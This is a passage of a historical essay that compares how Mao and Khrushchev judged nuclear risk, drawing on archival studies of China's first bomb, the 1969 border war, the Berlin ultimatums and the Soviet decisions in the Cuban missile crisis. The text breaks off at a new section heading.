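As China neared its first nuclear test, its leaders had to judge whether testing would provoke an attack. According to Chinese party histories, Zhou's commission on the program offered Mao a choice in September 1964 between testing soon and waiting until China had built more nuclear plants in the safety of the interior. Mao chose to test soon, reasoning that the bomb was for frightening people and might never be used, so it was better to have it early. He was betting that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would strike first, and neither did.

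China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The same day, the government promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances and proposed a world conference to ban them. Such a promise is easy to make and nobody can enforce it, least of all against a ruler like Mao, so the weapons China went on to build are better evidence. Gerson reports that five years after the test, the CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. The missiles used liquid fuel, which made them slow to prepare and easy to destroy on the ground. When Mao died in 1976, China still had no missile in service that could reach the US mainland.

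Poverty and the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted the weapons laboratories, partly explain why China's nuclear force was small under Mao. But M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, who have studied Chinese leaders' views on nuclear strategy, argue that Mao and his successors really believed a few weapons were enough to deter an attack. China kept its force small for decades after Mao's death, when it could have afforded a larger one, which supports their argument.

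Mao accepted some nuclear risks. In October 1966 he approved a test in which a missile carried a live nuclear warhead about 800 kilometres across western China. The test succeeded, but a failure could have dropped the warhead on his own people.

### Moving industry inland

The Third Front was a program to build factories, railways and power stations in the mountains of south-west and north-west China, far from the coast and the Soviet border. Mao pressed for it in 1964 and made his planners change a draft five-year plan that gave priority to food and clothing. The work sped up that August, after the United States bombed North Vietnam. Over roughly the next decade, the Third Front took about two-fifths of the state's investment. Much of the money went on factories that were hard to supply because the planners had hidden them in remote valleys.

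The Third Front is strong evidence that Mao took the danger of war more seriously than his speeches suggest, because spending on this scale makes no sense unless he thought an attack was possible and would be damaging. Fravel argues, however, that Mao was also using the threat of war to take economic policy away from party planners, whom he suspected of abandoning the revolution. If so, Mao was less afraid than the spending implies. The program also doesn't show much concern for civilians. It protected China's ability to go on fighting after its coastal cities were lost, which is close to what Mao had told the delegates in Moscow that China would do.

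### The border war with the Soviet Union, 1969

China and the Soviet Union disputed several uninhabited islands in the Ussuri River, and their patrols often clashed there. After a clash killed four Chinese in January 1968, the Chinese army began planning a counter-attack. That August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and then claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, and Chinese leaders feared that China might be next.

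In November 1968 Mao asked E. F. Hill, a visiting Australian communist, whether a world war was coming. Mao said he was not certain himself and suggested that they discuss it again in a year. He also told Hill that China was "in a sense, still a non-nuclear power" because it had so few weapons. *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, Chen and Wilson's collection of Chinese documents, includes the conversation.

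Three months later, Mao approved an attack on the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower. The General Staff and the foreign ministry had agreed to the plan, and Zhou oversaw the operation. On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao Island. The next morning, a smaller group marched across the ice in plain view, shouting slogans. When Soviet border guards came to send them away, both groups opened fire.

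Gerson concludes that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests instead that Mao needed a victory to celebrate at a party congress in April. Gerson, following Fravel, doubts this because China had been in worse turmoil in earlier years without starting a border war. The army had also begun planning more than a year before the congress. Mao probably didn't attack for the political benefit, though he may have welcomed it.

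Whatever his motive, Mao misjudged the Soviets. He and Zhou expected a single, limited fight, and Gerson finds no sign that they considered the nuclear balance before the attack. Soviet leaders wondered what else China might do if it was willing to attack a much stronger country. In June, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reminded a conference of communist parties how lightly Mao had spoken in 1957 about the death of half of humanity. The old speech now made Mao seem dangerous at a time when China was trying to look firm but defensive.

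On 15 March the two sides fought again on Zhenbao, and this time Soviet forces used tanks and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. Mao reportedly told the army to stop fighting. The Soviet government began to combine offers of talks with threats. Its premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to put him through. Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the power of Soviet nuclear rockets. In April, Zhou told Mao that the threats were an "empty show of strength". Four marshals whom Mao had asked to study the question reported in July that a major war was unlikely.

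Mao changed his mind in August. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in the far west. Two weeks later, the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Gerson thinks this news did more than the broadcasts to make the threat believable, because a government is unlikely to raise such a plan with others unless it is serious. On the day of the director's remarks, the Chinese leadership set up a group to prepare to move people and industries out of cities, and told people in the major cities to dig shelters. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive (2001) also show that the Chinese government was worried about a Soviet attack.

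China's leaders relied on the size of the army and the population rather than threatening nuclear retaliation, and warned that even a limited strike on the nuclear sites would start a long land war. When Zhou met Kosygin at Beijing airport on 11 September, he said that China would fight to the end if the Soviet Union destroyed its nuclear bases. He also stressed that China did not want war and that its nuclear force was small. China tested two nuclear devices later that month, but waited until October to announce them and gave them little publicity. Mao accepted the talks he had avoided since March rather than threaten first use, which China might have been tempted to do because its missiles were so few and vulnerable.

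The talks made Mao more afraid. According to the Soviet report on the airport meeting, which the Cold War International History Project published, Kosygin's side dismissed talk of a preventive strike as imperialist propaganda. Chinese leaders reviewed their own minutes and concluded that Kosygin had never firmly ruled one out. Soviet officials had been hinting at nuclear attack and denying it for six months, so another denial did little to reassure them.

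Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, came to suspect that the negotiations were cover for a surprise attack. They first expected one on 1 October, China's national day. When nothing happened, they took this as a sign that the attack was still coming, and expected it when the Soviet delegation arrived around 20 October. Mao said it was unwise to keep all the leaders in Beijing because one atom bomb could kill many of them. He left for Wuhan, in central China, and Lin flew to Suzhou.

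On 18 October Lin put China's missile forces on alert, the only time China has done so. Gerson writes that Lin acted without Mao's prior approval but insisted that only Mao could authorize a launch. The order included a type of missile not yet in service. Much of this comes from Lin's secretary and from Chinese accounts written after Lin died in disgrace in 1971, when blaming him was safe. If these accounts are right, even a leader as dominant as Mao did not fully control how ready his nuclear forces were to fire. Soviet commanders might have detected the preparations and mistaken them for the start of an attack.

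The Soviet delegation landed safely, and the talks opened on 20 October. Gerson found no evidence that the Soviet government had ever seriously intended a nuclear strike. Mao had ignored real threats for five months and then fled from an attack that was probably not coming. His flight is very hard to reconcile with indifference, at least to his own death and that of his government. But it does not show that he was cautious, because in both 1958 and 1969 he began the fighting on a poor guess about how the other side would react and became careful only after the guess proved wrong.

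### The famine of 1959 to 1961

The shelling of Jinmen helped launch the Great Leap Forward, which killed far more people than any of Mao's foreign crises. In his November 1958 report, Zhou said that tension with the United States had helped the party bring 96 percent of the countryside into communes within a few months, and gave this as a reason for not wanting the enemy to withdraw. The communes took peasants away from the harvest to make steel, officials reported crops that did not exist, and the state collected grain based on those reports. Most estimates of the deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from about 15 million to 45 million.

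Mao did not intend the famine, and he eased some policies in early 1959 when he heard of shortages. That July, Peng Dehuai wrote him a private letter criticizing the campaign. A year earlier, Mao had written to Peng about Jinmen, admitting that his plans had been hasty and asking for Peng's opinion. This time he treated the criticism as an attack, dismissed Peng, replaced him with Lin Biao and began a purge of people who shared Peng's doubts. Officials went back to promising impossible harvests, and the deadliest part of the famine followed. Mao did not agree to a real retreat until late 1960.

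Mao's conduct during the famine may reveal more about his attitude to risk than his speeches do, because the deaths were real and he had the power to reduce them. At Jinmen in 1958 and on the Soviet border in 1969, he faced foreign opponents whose warships and tanks he could not ignore, and he changed course within weeks or months. He was much slower to respond to the famine, when the victims were Chinese peasants, the warnings came from people he could dismiss, and changing course meant admitting that his own policy was wrong. The comparison has limits, since a famine builds up slowly and offers many chances to stop, while a nuclear war might offer none. But it does make his conduct in the two crises less reassuring.

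## Khrushchev's missile threats over Berlin

Mao spoke lightly about nuclear war before he had a bomb. Khrushchev had hydrogen bombs and understood better what they would do, yet he repeatedly threatened the West with nuclear war over Berlin between 1958 and 1961. He did not want or expect a war, and was counting on Western leaders to give way because they feared one too and believed he had far more missiles than he did.

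### The quarrel with Malenkov

Khrushchev became party leader in September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test. He later told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that he could not sleep for several days after learning the facts about nuclear weapons, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them.

On 12 March 1954 Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet premier and Khrushchev's main rival, said in a speech that a new world war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization. The United States had just tested a hydrogen bomb more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, and several colleagues then drafted an article on the danger, described in David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). They calculated that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the planet unfit for life.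 Later tests showed that this was too pessimistic about fallout, but it was the best advice the leadership had. Malenkov, Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, received the draft at the start of April and never published it.

Malenkov's colleagues disliked his speech, and within weeks he was saying that a war would destroy only capitalism. Khrushchev still told the Central Committee in January 1955 that the original statement was theoretically wrong and politically harmful, and Molotov added that communists should talk about destroying the bourgeoisie, not civilization. Malenkov lost the premiership on 8 February. *Khrushchev at his Most Khrushchevian*, by the biographer William Taubman, includes the transcript of a party meeting from the same day.

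A year later Khrushchev told a party congress that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable. By 1963 the party leadership under him was arguing against Mao, much as Malenkov had argued earlier, that a nuclear war would kill workers and capitalists alike. Khrushchev had received the physicists' warning nine months before he denounced Malenkov, so he probably objected more to his rival than to the idea, and his 1955 speeches were a poor guide to his beliefs.

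### Threats without missiles

Khrushchev wrongly believed that his bluff had worked in the Suez crisis of November 1956. When British and French forces attacked Egypt, the Soviet government threatened to use force against them, although its missiles that could in theory reach London and Paris were not yet on combat duty. Britain and France stopped because of American pressure. *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, reconstructs his reasoning using Presidium records declassified in 2003, and the New York Sun's *Nikita Khrushchev's Hard Bargains* reviews their findings.

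The missile test and satellite launches of 1957 allowed Khrushchev to make larger bluffs. They showed that the Soviet Union could build an intercontinental missile, but foreigners could not easily find out how many it had.

| Date | Khrushchev's claim | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | He could launch ten or twenty satellites the next day by replacing warheads with instruments | Test missiles only |
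| January 1959 | Serial production of intercontinental missiles was under way | None ready for combat |
| November 1959 | One factory had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year | The first launch site was close to entering service |
| October 1960 | Factories were turning out rockets like sausages | A few launchers |
| Summer 1961 | He could answer any American attack in kind | About five launchers at most |

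The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, was expensive and unreliable, and crews needed many hours to prepare it for launch. By early 1962 the Soviet Union had built only five launch sites for it. Khrushchev's son Sergei, a rocket engineer, remembered asking his father how he could say the country was producing missiles like sausages when it had only two or three intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was to make the Americans believe it.

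Khrushchev was better able to carry out his threats against Western Europe, since Soviet bombers could reach it and, from 1959, so could a growing number of medium-range missiles. The claim about 250 rockets left out their range, so it may have been less a plain lie than a way to make listeners assume the worst. HistoryNet's *Khrushchev's Cold War*, another review of Fursenko and Naftali, calls the Soviet Union of these years "a nuclear paper tiger".

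### The ultimatum of November 1958

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops were stationed there under agreements from the end of the Second World War. East Germans could cross into it freely and travel on to West Germany, and many skilled workers and professionals did. Khrushchev also feared that West Germany would obtain nuclear weapons and eventually absorb the poorer East Germany.

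On 10 November 1958 Khrushchev announced that he would hand Soviet control functions in Berlin to the East Germans. He explained the plan that day to the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, in a conversation Selvage translated in *Khrushchev’s November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*. Under the plan, the Western powers would have to recognize East Germany in practice by asking it for access to the city. Khrushchev said there would be tension and perhaps a blockade, but no war, because "our missiles can hit them directly". He also said a few bombs would be enough for West Germany, Britain and France.

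Khrushchev could carry out the plan without attacking anyone. East Germany would post guards on the roads to Berlin, and the West would have to either deal with them or force its way past. He expected Western leaders to deal with the guards if they feared nuclear war as much as he did.

Khrushchev told Gomułka that he did not intend to approach the Western governments for talks, but seventeen days later he gave them six months to negotiate a German peace treaty and turn West Berlin into a demilitarized "free city". Otherwise, he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and give it control of the access routes to West Berlin. Fursenko and Naftali credit his deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, with leading opposition in the Presidium to the original plan, which would explain the change. The planning was poor. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, calls the ultimatum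 "ninety percent improvisation", since Gromyko did not draft the treaties until late December.

Khrushchev threatened the West in public but reassured it in private. Soon after the ultimatum, a KGB officer in Washington passed Vice-President Nixon a note telling him not to worry, because there would be no war over Berlin. In January 1959 Mikoyan told President Eisenhower that Moscow did not want to fight over the city. These messages reduced the danger of war but also weakened his threats.

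The 27 May 1959 deadline passed during a conference of foreign ministers in Geneva, where both German states sat as observers. Khrushchev counted this as a success. In June he told the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, that he did not know whether he would ever sign a separate treaty, but that the prospect was a "Damocles' sword" to hold over the West. Hope Harrison, who translated the records of the talks, shows him wavering between pressure and retreat. He warned Ulbricht against cornering the West and suggested dropping time limits, then set a new limit the next day.

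Eisenhower then invited Khrushchev to the United States, and when they met at Camp David in September, Khrushchev put off the Berlin deadline. The thaw ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and Khrushchev wrecked a summit in Paris over it. Even then he did not sign the treaty. In November he promised Ulbricht that they would crowd the Western powers out of West Berlin gradually, "but without war". He also said that if the West still refused an agreement in 1961, he would have to sign or lose prestige. According to Zubok, he had restricted his own choices.

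### Vienna and the Wall

In April 1961 Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people over a treaty with East Germany. Fursenko and Naftali report that on 26 May, as he prepared to meet President John F. Kennedy, he told the Presidium that the chance of avoiding war was more than 95 percent, even if Soviet forces had to shoot down aircraft flying to West Berlin. He was therefore willing to accept up to a one-in-twenty chance of a war that he believed nobody could win. His deputy, Mikoyan, thought he was underestimating the danger and objected that the Americans might respond with conventional weapons.

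The two leaders met in Vienna in early June. Kennedy wanted to discuss how a war might start by accident. According to Washington Monthly, Khrushchev lost his temper, shouted that he was sick of the word "miscalculation", and said that if the United States wanted war, so be it. He demanded a Berlin settlement by 31 December and threatened a military response if the West tried to use its access rights after a treaty. Kennedy replied that it would be a cold winter.

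Historians disagree about what Khrushchev made of Kennedy. In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from the memoirs of the Soviet defector Arkady Shevchenko, a colleague recalls Khrushchev calling Kennedy a mere "boy" who would give in to pressure. Zubok thinks Kennedy's apparent weakness came to worry Khrushchev. On 25 July Kennedy announced a military build-up and warned that the United States would fight for West Berlin. Khrushchev, who was entertaining the American envoy John McCloy on the Black Sea, told him that Kennedy would probably be the last president of the United States if he started a war.

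A week later he sounded much less sure of himself. He told communist leaders in Moscow that the United States was "a barely governed state" and that war was possible, because Kennedy might be too weak to control the generals and arms makers around him. He now feared the kind of unintended war he had refused to discuss in Vienna. He said he missed John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's combative secretary of state, who would go to the brink of war but never start one.

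His worry also exposed a flaw in his use of missile threats, which could frighten a rational president but were of little use against one who could not control his own government. In 1958 he had argued that Soviet missiles would stop the West from fighting. By August 1961, in Zubok's reading, he cared less about the number of missiles than about whether anyone in Washington had enough authority to hold back.

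The crisis was driving more East Germans to leave while they still could. In March Ulbricht had asked to close the border in Berlin, but the other Warsaw Pact leaders had refused. Khrushchev now approved the closure and, according to his memoirs, sent for a better map of the city. He kept the plan secret even from other members of the Presidium. On 13 August East German forces began sealing off West Berlin, and the Western powers protested but did nothing to stop them.

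Zubok treats the Wall as partly a response to Kennedy's speech of 25 July. But Yuli Kvitsinsky, then a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy in East Berlin, recalled that Khrushchev's approval arrived in early July. If he was right, the flood of refugees had already persuaded Khrushchev, and the speech only confirmed that he should avoid anything riskier. Both accounts rest on memory, though Khrushchev dictated his memoirs within about ten years of the Wall and Kvitsinsky gave his version decades later. The Wall closed the escape route without affecting Western troops or their access to the city, so Khrushchev could solve Ulbricht's most urgent problem and put off the treaty.

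### The superbomb, the exposure and the tanks

Khrushchev accompanied this retreat with the largest display of nuclear force in history. In July he told Soviet weapons scientists that he would resume nuclear testing. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note saying that new tests would help the Americans and damage the test ban talks. Khrushchev answered in front of the other guests that scientists should leave politics to politicians, and that he would be a weakling if he listened to people like Sakharov.

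On 17 October Khrushchev opened a party congress by dropping the 31 December deadline and announcing the upcoming test of a 50-megaton bomb. His scientists had designed it for twice that power, but he joked that a full-size explosion might break all the windows in Moscow. They tested it over the Arctic on 30 October. The bomb weighed about 27 tonnes, and no Soviet missile in service could carry it. Khrushchev needed it mainly for its effect on foreigners and on the delegates, who had just heard him abandon another deadline.

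By then the Americans knew he was bluffing. Satellite photographs had shown very few missile sites, and in September US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental launchers, still more than existed. Kennedy approved plans for Berlin that could escalate from small conventional actions to nuclear war. He worried that Khrushchev might act before new American troops arrived in Europe. He therefore approved a speech about American nuclear strength, timed to reach Khrushchev at the congress, according to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*.

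In a speech on 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, listed some 600 heavy bombers, dozens of intercontinental missiles and six submarines carrying nuclear missiles. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He avoided giving the number of Soviet missiles, but Khrushchev could work out that the Americans had a good idea of it.

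Six days later, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall, after East German guards demanded papers from American officials. Khrushchev had received false intelligence that Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in Berlin, was about to storm the Wall. Zubok writes that Khrushchev did not believe Kennedy was behind the supposed plan and contacted him, and both sides pulled back. A direct channel between the leaders kept the mistake from becoming more dangerous, although a tank crew could have opened fire before either leader knew about it.

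### The full glass

Khrushchev explained his approach to the Presidium on 8 January 1962 (the New York Sun review gives the year as 1961). He compared it to a meniscus, the curved surface that lets water stand above the rim of a glass. He wanted to increase the pressure on the West without adding the last drop that would make the glass overflow. Without such tension, he said, "we let the enemy live peacefully". He also thought the pressure would discourage the Americans from exploiting their superiority in weapons.

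Khrushchev was describing brinkmanship, but he was more confident that he could control it than the events of 1961 justified. Keeping a crisis just short of war, like filling a glass to the brim, required him to know how close war already was and to prevent anyone else from setting it off. Over Berlin, he had misjudged Kennedy's response and received false reports about Clay, and his ally Ulbricht kept asking for more.

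Mikoyan, the most notable of the colleagues who objected, opposed Khrushchev in 1958 and again in May 1961, and kept his place in the leadership both times. Mao, by contrast, dismissed Peng Dehuai over a private letter. Mikoyan's dissent probably changed the form of the first ultimatum, but it did not stop the second. By the time Khrushchev fell in 1964, he "basically was Soviet foreign policy", Sergey Radchenko says in ChinaTalk's *The Soviet Cold War Machine*. Colleagues could argue with Khrushchev in meetings, but they could hardly object to a plan he had kept secret, as he did with the Wall.

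### Explaining the gamble

Harrison gives the most weight to East Germany. In *Driving the Soviets up the Wall* (2003), she argues that Ulbricht used his state's weakness to pull Khrushchev further than he wanted to go, because Khrushchev could not let East Germany collapse. Her argument fits 1961, when Ulbricht pressed for the border closure and eventually got it. It fits the beginning of the crisis less well, since the documents she uses from June 1959 show that Ulbricht was no more militant than Khrushchev. Khrushchev also refused Ulbricht's larger demands, which were a separate treaty and West Berlin itself.

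Radchenko's *To Run the World* (2024) puts more emphasis on Khrushchev's desire for recognition. He wanted the Americans to accept the Soviet Union as an equal, and nuclear threats got their attention. Zubok's evidence supports this. Khrushchev expected the West to show him as much respect as it had shown Stalin at Yalta in 1945, and he was delighted when Eisenhower told him that he could become the greatest political figure in history. His desire for recognition also explains why he let deadlines lapse whenever the West offered a meeting.

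The missile claims also served a domestic purpose. Khrushchev wanted to spend less on soldiers and more on food and housing, and in January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men because missiles had made many of them unnecessary. For this policy to work, both his generals and his enemies had to believe in the missiles. But the Berlin crisis led him to suspend the cuts in July 1961 and raise the military budget by about a third.

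The role of Khrushchev's temperament is harder to judge. Taubman's biography portrays an impulsive and insecure man who started crises without knowing how to end them. In *Kulmination der Berlin-Krise (Herbst 1960 bis Herbst 1962)*, a collection of Khrushchev's secret talks, the German historian Wettig (2011) likewise finds him driven by strong emotions and personal notions. Zubok denies that bad temper caused the crisis and points to real fears about West Germany. Temperament explains the hasty ultimatum and the shouting in Vienna well, but not Khrushchev's repeated decisions to stop, which suggest that he remained frightened of the war he was threatening. Wettig also concludes in an earlier volume of the documents, *Anfangsjahre der Berlin-Krise (Herbst 1958 bis Herbst 1960)*, that Khrushchev was not prepared to risk nuclear war in the end. That is probably true of his intentions, but by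 his own estimate in May 1961 he was already running some risk of war.

### What the bluff gained

The threats won Khrushchev the Geneva conference, a visit to the United States and some recognition for East Germany. The Wall kept East Germany from collapsing for another 28 years. But he never got the peace treaty or the free city, and the Western troops stayed. His boasts also helped convince many Americans that they were falling behind in missiles. Kennedy came to office promising to catch up, then expanded programs that left the Soviet Union even further behind.

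Khrushchev kept claiming military equality with the United States after Gilpatric's speech. On 11 December 1961 he dictated a memorandum for the West German ambassador, saying that even the Americans admitted "the forces are equal right now". He needed the claim because he was trying to persuade West Germany that NATO could never reunite the country by force. He also warned that arms races had always ended in war.

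The exposure made Khrushchev's threat much weaker, but his demands stayed the same. Few of his missiles could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but he had many medium-range ones that could reach it from Cuba, and in 1962 he decided to send some there. Fursenko and Naftali believe that he hoped to use them to force a settlement in Berlin. Zubok disagrees, arguing that the Wall had already given Khrushchev most of what he needed there. A Presidium protocol in the Wilson Center Digital Archive gives Fursenko and Naftali some support. After months without discussing Berlin, Khrushchev raised it at the meeting where he went over the timetable for shipping the missiles.

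## The Soviet decisions in the Cuban missile crisis

On 21 May 1962, the day after he returned from Bulgaria, Khrushchev proposed that the Soviet Union secretly station nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from the United States. Fidel Castro's government had defeated an invasion by CIA-backed exiles at the Bay of Pigs a year earlier, and Khrushchev expected the Americans to try again. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

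Historians can follow much of the Soviet decision-making because Vladimir Malin, head of the party's General Department, took notes at Presidium meetings. His notes are fragmentary and often omit the speaker's name. The military side became clearer in 2022, when the Russian defence ministry declassified files on the operation. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok (2023) used those files and newly opened party records to argue that Khrushchev's plan was badly thought out and could have worked only with improbable luck.

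### The idea and its motives

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the idea of putting missiles in Cuba came to him in Bulgaria, but he may have had it earlier. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Garthoff (1988) gathered recollections from Soviet officials and their families. Khrushchev's aide Fyodor Burlatsky said that during a holiday in the Crimea that spring, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, pointed across the Black Sea and mentioned the American missiles in Turkey. Anastas Mikoyan's son Sergo said that Khrushchev first raised the plan with Mikoyan alone, in late April or early May.

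Malin's notes for 21 May, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), record Khrushchev's proposal under the question of how to help Cuba. Khrushchev wanted a defence treaty with Castro and nuclear missiles under Soviet command. Malin wrote, "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it," and a line later, "This will be an offensive policy." According to Garthoff's sources, Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles after the American congressional elections in November.

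Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, weighs five possible motives for placing the missiles in Cuba. He ranks highest the defence of Cuba and the wish to make up for Soviet inferiority in long-range missiles. He gives less weight to Khrushchev's need for a success after several failures, his resentment of the American missiles in Turkey, and Berlin. Radchenko and Zubok add a fear that China would use the loss of Cuba to challenge Khrushchev's leadership of world communism.

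Khrushchev was probably sincere when he said he wanted to defend Cuba. He gave this reason in May, when he proposed the plan, and again on the evening of 22 October, before he knew how the crisis would end. His statements after the retreat are weak evidence, because he always stressed the defence of Cuba then, and it was the one aim he could claim to have achieved.

The defence of Cuba does not explain the choice of weapons, however. A treaty and a Soviet garrison might have protected Castro, and two of Kennedy's senior advisers later agreed that the United States would have found it much harder to object to missiles sent openly. Khrushchev's plan also included missiles that could reach almost anywhere in the continental United States. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, writes that the Americans had about 177 intercontinental missiles in 1962 and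 the Soviet Union probably had 20 to 44. Morgan estimates that the missiles in Cuba would have doubled or tripled the number of Soviet warheads able to reach the United States. Khrushchev had bluffed about his missiles for years, and putting them in Cuba was a quick and cheap way to gain some of the strength he had claimed.

### Mikoyan's objections and the unanimous vote

Mikoyan had opposed Khrushchev over Berlin and opposed him again over Cuba. His son told Garthoff that Mikoyan objected that Castro would not accept the risk and that the Americans would find the missiles before they were ready. HistoryNet adds a third objection, that the Americans would then bomb the launchers and kill Soviet soldiers.

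Khrushchev proposed to test the first two objections by sending Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the new commander of the missile forces, to ask Castro for permission and find out whether the missiles could be hidden. Mikoyan agreed because he was sure that Castro would refuse and that the soldiers would find the plan unworkable.

Malin recorded none of these objections, so the account depends heavily on Mikoyan's family. The Presidium returned to the plan three days later, and Colonel General Semyon Ivanov of the General Staff wrote the result by hand on the back of the planning document. According to his *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* (Ivanov, 1962), every member spoke, including Mikoyan, and they approved the plan "entirely and unanimously", subject to Castro's agreement. The notes also correct Garthoff, whose sources had told him that the full Presidium learned of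 the decision only after Khrushchev's small circle had made it.

Khrushchev wrote "agree" at the top of the plan, and fifteen other leaders signed below. Radchenko and Zubok think he wanted the signatures so that nobody could disown the operation if it failed. That suggests he knew the plan might fail and that his colleagues might blame him. It also suggests he cared more about sharing the blame than about hearing their doubts.

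### The advice about palm trees

Biryuzov arrived in Cuba on 29 May, posing as an agricultural engineer named Petrov. To Mikoyan's surprise, Castro accepted the missiles, which he saw as Cuba's contribution to the strength of the socialist countries. Biryuzov, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, then reported that the island's palm trees would hide them.

The Presidium heard his report on 10 June. *Presidium Protocol 35* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records Khrushchev telling the meeting, "I think that we will win this operation." Malin did not list Mikoyan among those present.

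At another meeting that month, Aleksei Dementyev, a Soviet military adviser in Cuba, began to explain that the missiles could not be hidden from American spy planes. Radchenko and Zubok report that Malinovsky kicked him under the table to silence him. In July, Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the chosen sites and saw that the palms were too sparse to hide the missiles. They stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. His superior in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, twice asked the General Staff for permission to move some of the missiles to better sites. The planners refused both times, in some cases because the new sites did not match the directive their superiors had already approved, and apparently nobody told Khrushchev.

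The files suggest that the officers in Cuba understood the missile sites could be discovered and reported the danger. The men who received their reports did not pass them on because they did not want to reopen a decision Khrushchev had made. Mikoyan had foreseen the risk of discovery, but he wrongly expected the military to raise it. The political scientists Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow had earlier offered a different explanation, that Soviet troops failed to camouflage the sites because their standard procedures had never required it.

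### What went to Cuba

The plan of 24 May called for about 44,000 troops, 1,800 construction specialists and 60 ballistic missiles. The New York Review of Books puts the full planned force at some 50,000. Eighty-five ships carried men and supplies to Cuba between July and October. About 42,000 troops had arrived when the crisis began, four times as many as American intelligence believed.

| Weapon | Purpose | Nuclear warheads | State by late October |
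|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | Cities as far away as Washington and New York | 36 | 36 missiles in Cuba, with 24 launchers |
| R-14 intermediate-range missile | Almost all of the continental United States | 24 | Warheads in Cuba; all 24 missiles still at sea |
| Coastal cruise missile | Ships and landing forces | 80 | In Cuba |
| Luna short-range rocket | Troops on the battlefield | 12 | In Cuba |
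| Il-28 bomber | Ships and landing forces | 6 bombs | In Cuba |

The last three rows list tactical nuclear weapons. Washington did not know their warheads were in Cuba, so an American invasion force would have landed within range of nearly a hundred of them.

Kennedy warned publicly on 4 and 13 September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, but Khrushchev went ahead. Fursenko and Naftali report that he responded to the first warning by adding the Luna rockets and the nuclear bombs. He had made no plan for what to do if the Americans discovered the missiles before they were ready.

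The Soviet troops were badly prepared for Cuba. Nobody had given Statsenko's team maps or interpreters. Rain delayed construction, and the camouflage nets, green to match Russian forests, stood out against the dry Cuban landscape. The first missile site was not ready until 20 October, four days after Kennedy saw the photographs.

### The night of 22 October

The Presidium met at ten in the evening Moscow time on 22 October, four hours before Kennedy's broadcast. Its members knew he was about to make an important announcement on Cuba but not what he would say. *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records Khrushchev telling them that he had wanted to intimidate the United States, not to start a war. "The tragic thing — they can attack, and we will respond," he said, adding that this could grow into a large-scale war. He also regretted that they had not published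 the treaty with Castro.

Khrushchev thought the Americans might blockade Cuba, attack it or do nothing. If they attacked, the Cubans could declare that all the weapons were theirs and threaten to respond. Or the Soviets could use the tactical nuclear weapons but hold back the missiles aimed at the United States. At one point Khrushchev seems to have favoured an instruction along these lines, allowing Pliev to use tactical weapons against an airborne landing. Malinovsky then urged his colleagues to wait until one in the morning, because otherwise they would give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves.

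Historians disagree about who held Khrushchev back. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's editors credit Malinovsky's advice to wait. Fursenko's *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962* credits Mikoyan with calming Khrushchev and discrediting Malinovsky. Malin listed Mikoyan as a speaker but wrote down nothing he said, so his notes cannot settle the question. The leadership quickly dropped the idea. At 23:30 Malinovsky ordered Pliev to prepare to repel a landing with every weapon except the missiles and the nuclear warheads, according to a telegram in the archive.

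Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Garthoff's sources remembered that Khrushchev was angry and at first wanted to let the ships sail through it, and that Mikoyan talked him out of this. If so, he changed his mind quickly, because when the Presidium met again at ten in the morning on 23 October, it ordered most of the ships to turn back. It made an exception for the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was carrying the R-14 warheads and 44 of the cruise missile warheads and was close enough to reach a Cuban port before the blockade began.

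The next day Khrushchev sent Kennedy a message threatening to ignore the blockade. As he had over Berlin, he made threats while taking care to avoid a clash.

### Who could have fired the tactical weapons

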